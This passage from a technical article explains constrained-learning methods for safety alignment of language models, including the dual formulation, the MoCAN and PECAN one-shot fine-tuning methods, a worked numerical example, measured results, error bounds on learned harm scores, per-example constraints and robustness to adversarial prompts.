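Here π is the model in training, which gives each possible answer a probability, and π₀ is the starting model. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀. The limit c is the starting model's average harm minus a margin b that the user chooses. This is a constrained learning problem once the sign of the objective is reversed.

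The formulation is older than the Penn paper. Safe RLHF, by Dai and colleagues (2024), also limits average harm. It trains with primal-dual updates, which adjust the model and the dual variable in turn. Huang and colleagues take their duality result from a paper on safe reinforcement learning that Chamon and Ribeiro co-wrote, but they don't cite the theory of PACC learning.

### The best model for a given price of harm

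The Lagrangian adds ν(c − E[h]) to the objective, so each unit of expected harm, E[h], lowers the Lagrangian by the dual variable ν. For a given ν, the optimal model is given by a formula that is derived one prompt at a time.

1. Give each answer the net score s(y) = r(y) − νh(y). The model should maximize Σ π(y)s(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)).
2. Let Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β), and define a new distribution π_ν(y) = π₀(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z. Taking logarithms gives s(y) = β ln(π_ν(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.
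3. Put this expression for s into step 1. The terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves β ln Z − β·KL(π, π_ν). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so π_ν is the unique best choice.

The highest value of the Lagrangian is therefore

D(ν) = νc + β·E[ ln Z ]

where the average runs over prompts. Because the original problem is a maximization, the best price minimizes D. The slope of D is c minus the average harm of π_ν, so the minimum lies where the harm just meets the limit, or at ν = 0 if the limit doesn't bind. The curvature is the average variance of the harm score within a prompt, divided by β. It is never negative, so D is convex. (For scores no larger than G, the paper bounds the curvature by G/β. The correct bound is G²/β, so the step size in its convergence proof is too large when G exceeds 1.)

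If some model stays strictly within the limit, the duality gap is zero, because the problem optimizes over all distributions of answers. The KL term also ensures that only one model is optimal for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. In general constrained learning, different models could tie for optimal at the same value, which caused trouble.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked house. Answer A gives full lock-picking instructions, B explains how to find a locksmith and prove ownership, and C refuses. Their rewards are 4, 3 and 0, and their harm scores are 4, 1 and 0. The starting model chooses each a third of the time, and β = 1.

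| Price ν | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Average reward | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 72.1 | 26.5 | 1.3 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| 0.5 | 35.9 | 59.2 | 4.9 | 3.21 | 2.03 |
| 1 | 10.7 | 78.7 | 10.7 | 2.79 | 1.21 |
| 1.275 | 4.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 72.7 | 26.8 | 2.20 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 88.1 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Training for reward alone nearly doubles the harm. With a weight of 0.5 on harm, the model is still more harmful than it was before training. If the limit is 1, the best weight is 1.275, which makes the model both more helpful and less harmful than it was at the start. Much higher weights mostly produce refusals.

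### Fine-tuning once

A primal-dual method has to train the language model further each time it changes ν. Huang and colleagues avoid this because D depends only on answers from the starting model. Their main algorithm, MoCAN, works as follows.

1. Sample many answers to each prompt from the starting model, and score their reward and harm.
2. Find the ν that minimizes D. Each step only reweights the stored answers, so it needs no training.
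3. Take pairs of answers and label one of each pair as preferred, at random, with a probability that increases with its lead in net score.
4. Fine-tune the model once on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result is π_ν.

PECAN, a variant, needs no scoring models. It first fine-tunes one model on human judgments of helpfulness and another on judgments of safety, then uses their probabilities, relative to the starting model's, as scores. With one constraint, this "one-shot" method involves three rounds of fine-tuning.

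Step 2 needs many answers per prompt because a few of the best answers dominate the estimate. With the experiments' β of 0.1, an answer whose net score is higher by 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the estimated Lagrange multiplier was too high, especially for strict limits. The number of prompts mattered less, and about 600 were enough for reasonably large margins.

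### Measured safety and helpfulness

Huang and colleagues aligned a seven-billion-parameter version of Alpaca using PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which contains about 30,000 pairs of answers with human judgments of safety and helpfulness. The reward and harm models came from the Safe RLHF project. The table compares the drop in average harm predicted in step 2, using 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with the drop measured on test prompts after fine-tuning. If the harm scores of two answers differ by 1, there is a 73% chance that a rater will judge the lower-scoring answer safer.

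| Price ν | Predicted drop in harm | Measured drop (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the model was safer than predicted. At the three highest weights on safety, most of the interval lies below the prediction, so the model may miss a strict limit by a few tenths. Training and measurement used the same harm model, so these figures don't show whether people would find the answers safer.

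In a more independent test, GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model. Huang and colleagues report that MoCAN was the safest method tested at any given level of helpfulness, ahead of Safe RLHF and of DPO models trained only for safety or only for helpfulness. PECAN did slightly worse than MoCAN. The comparison with Safe RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the dual step, because the Safe RLHF model also used a different training algorithm, PPO, and a much larger dataset.

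The comparison has no separate baseline with a fixed penalty weight. One trained the same way would produce the same models, because once ν is known, MoCAN trains on reward minus ν times harm. The dual step removes the need to search for the weight, so a user can state the desired margin and get the weight before any fine-tuning.

Each model took about 15 hours on a single A6000 graphics processor, compared with a reported 20 hours for another constrained method on a faster A100. Huang and colleagues estimate that Safe RLHF, whose developers reported no running time, would take 40 to 60 hours. They lacked the computing power to test larger models.

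### Adjusting the price during training

The one-shot method's multiplier ν is correct for the ideal model π_ν, but a real network only approximates that model, and MoCAN doesn't correct ν if the trained network violates the constraint. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025), by Ribeiro, Hounie, Bastani, Ding and others, therefore goes back to alternating between updating the model and updating ν. It proves that the result is optimal up to an approximation error like the one in PACC learning. Here the error depends on how well the network can represent the ideal distribution. The repeated updates require additional training, which the one-shot method was designed to avoid.

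As in general constrained learning, repeated updates may also cycle without settling. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with "optimistic" updates, which use the previous step to predict the next one. Outside Penn, *L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a language model on a task while requiring it to meet application-specific limits.

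### When the harm score is wrong

All these methods limit a learned score, which may differ from actual harm. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the damage. Let e be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated difference in harm between two answers from the starting model. The true harm then exceeds the limit by at most

e·(1 + √R)/√2

where R is the average of (π/π₀)² over the starting model's answers. R measures how strongly the trained model concentrates on answers that used to be rare. If it gives only the best hundredth of the starting model's answers, R is 100 and an error of 0.1 can grow to 0.78. If it gives only the best ten-thousandth, the error can grow to 7.1, more than any margin in the experiments. The guarantee is thus weakest when training has changed the model most, because the harm model's accuracy on typical answers implies little about its accuracy on rare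 ones.

The matching guarantee for helpfulness further requires that the truly best model also meet the limit according to the learned score. If the limit binds, that model is exactly at the limit, so even a small overestimate of its harm violates this condition. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that scoring models are imperfect and leave it to future work to develop methods that account for their errors.

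### A limit for every example

Even if the harm score is perfectly accurate, a limit on average harm allows rare severe failures. In the worked example, the model meets its limit of 1 exactly but still gives the lock-picking instructions about once in 21 answers. No finite multiplier ν brings that rate to zero, because π_ν gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could give. Averaging over prompts can also hide a severe failure on a single prompt. If 99 prompts have a harm of 0.5 and one has a harm of 50, the average is 0.995, which is still within the limit.

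*Everywhere Learning*, by Boero, Hounie, Chamon and Ribeiro, instead requires the loss to stay below c on almost every example. Each training example then gets its own dual variable, which is large if that example's constraint strongly affects the solution and similar examples are rare.

Such constraints can be very hard to learn from samples. Suppose a number θ should be as close to 1 as possible without exceeding any value of a random variable x that ranges from 0 to 1. The right answer is 0, but a learner can only choose the smallest x in its sample. If x is uniform, the smallest of 1,000 examples is about 0.001. If the chance of a value below t is exp(−1/t) for small t, the smallest is about 0.14 with 1,000 examples and 0.07 with a million. The dual variable is unbounded in this problem because the solution depends entirely on a point that the sample almost never comes near.

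The remedy is to cap every dual variable at some number γ. This gives the same dual problem as letting examples exceed their limits with a penalty of γ per unit of excess. Apart from the duality gap, training then minimizes the average loss plus γ times the average excess over c. This brings back a fixed penalty weight, but it applies only to the part of each loss above the limit. A smaller γ makes the sampling error easier to control but permits larger violations.

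The experiment trains a classifier that receives a programming problem and a plan for several AI agents to solve it together, and predicts whether they will succeed. It doesn't train a language model or measure safety. The problems come from two benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, and HumanEval supplies far fewer of the training examples. As the theory predicts, the HumanEval examples received larger dual variables. With γ = 1, accuracy on HumanEval rose by 10.0% relative to ordinary training and the loss fell by 11.2%. On MBPP the loss rose by 41.1%, but accuracy fell by only 0.7%, because most of the added loss came from examples that the classifier still got right.

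Without the cap, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5. At that loss, the classifier gives the right label a probability of just 22%, so the constraint prevents only very confident mistakes. The theoretical guarantee for new data is also weaker than the name suggests, because it bounds the share of examples that violate the limit but not the size of the violations. A rare severe failure remains possible.

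The paper also sketches a version for fine-tuning language models. The model should stay close to its old behaviour on old prompts while assigning a probability of at least c to a correct answer for every new training prompt. Long answers would need a lower c, since a 100-word answer has a probability of only about 0.003% even if each word has a probability of 90%. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) studies pointwise constraints for supervised fine-tuning and cites the PACC theory.

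### Prompts chosen by an attacker

The constraints average over prompts like those in the training data, whereas an attacker looks for prompts on which the model fails. In principle, the formula for π_ν offers some protection against such attacks, because it lowers the probability of harmful answers at every prompt where the harm score is accurate and the starting model gives safe answers a reasonable probability. But fine-tuning fits a network to π_ν only on the training prompts, and no theorem in the one-shot paper bounds the difference between the network and π_ν on other prompts. Huang and colleagues tested their models on ordinary benchmark prompts, without an attacker who adapts to the model.

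A stronger constraint, modeled on the robust training problem, would limit the harm under the worst alteration of each prompt. Fine-tuning would then have to repeatedly find strong attacks on the current model. The one-shot method couldn't compute the constraint's weight (its Lagrange multiplier) in advance, because it relies on a fixed set of prompts and stored answers from the starting model.
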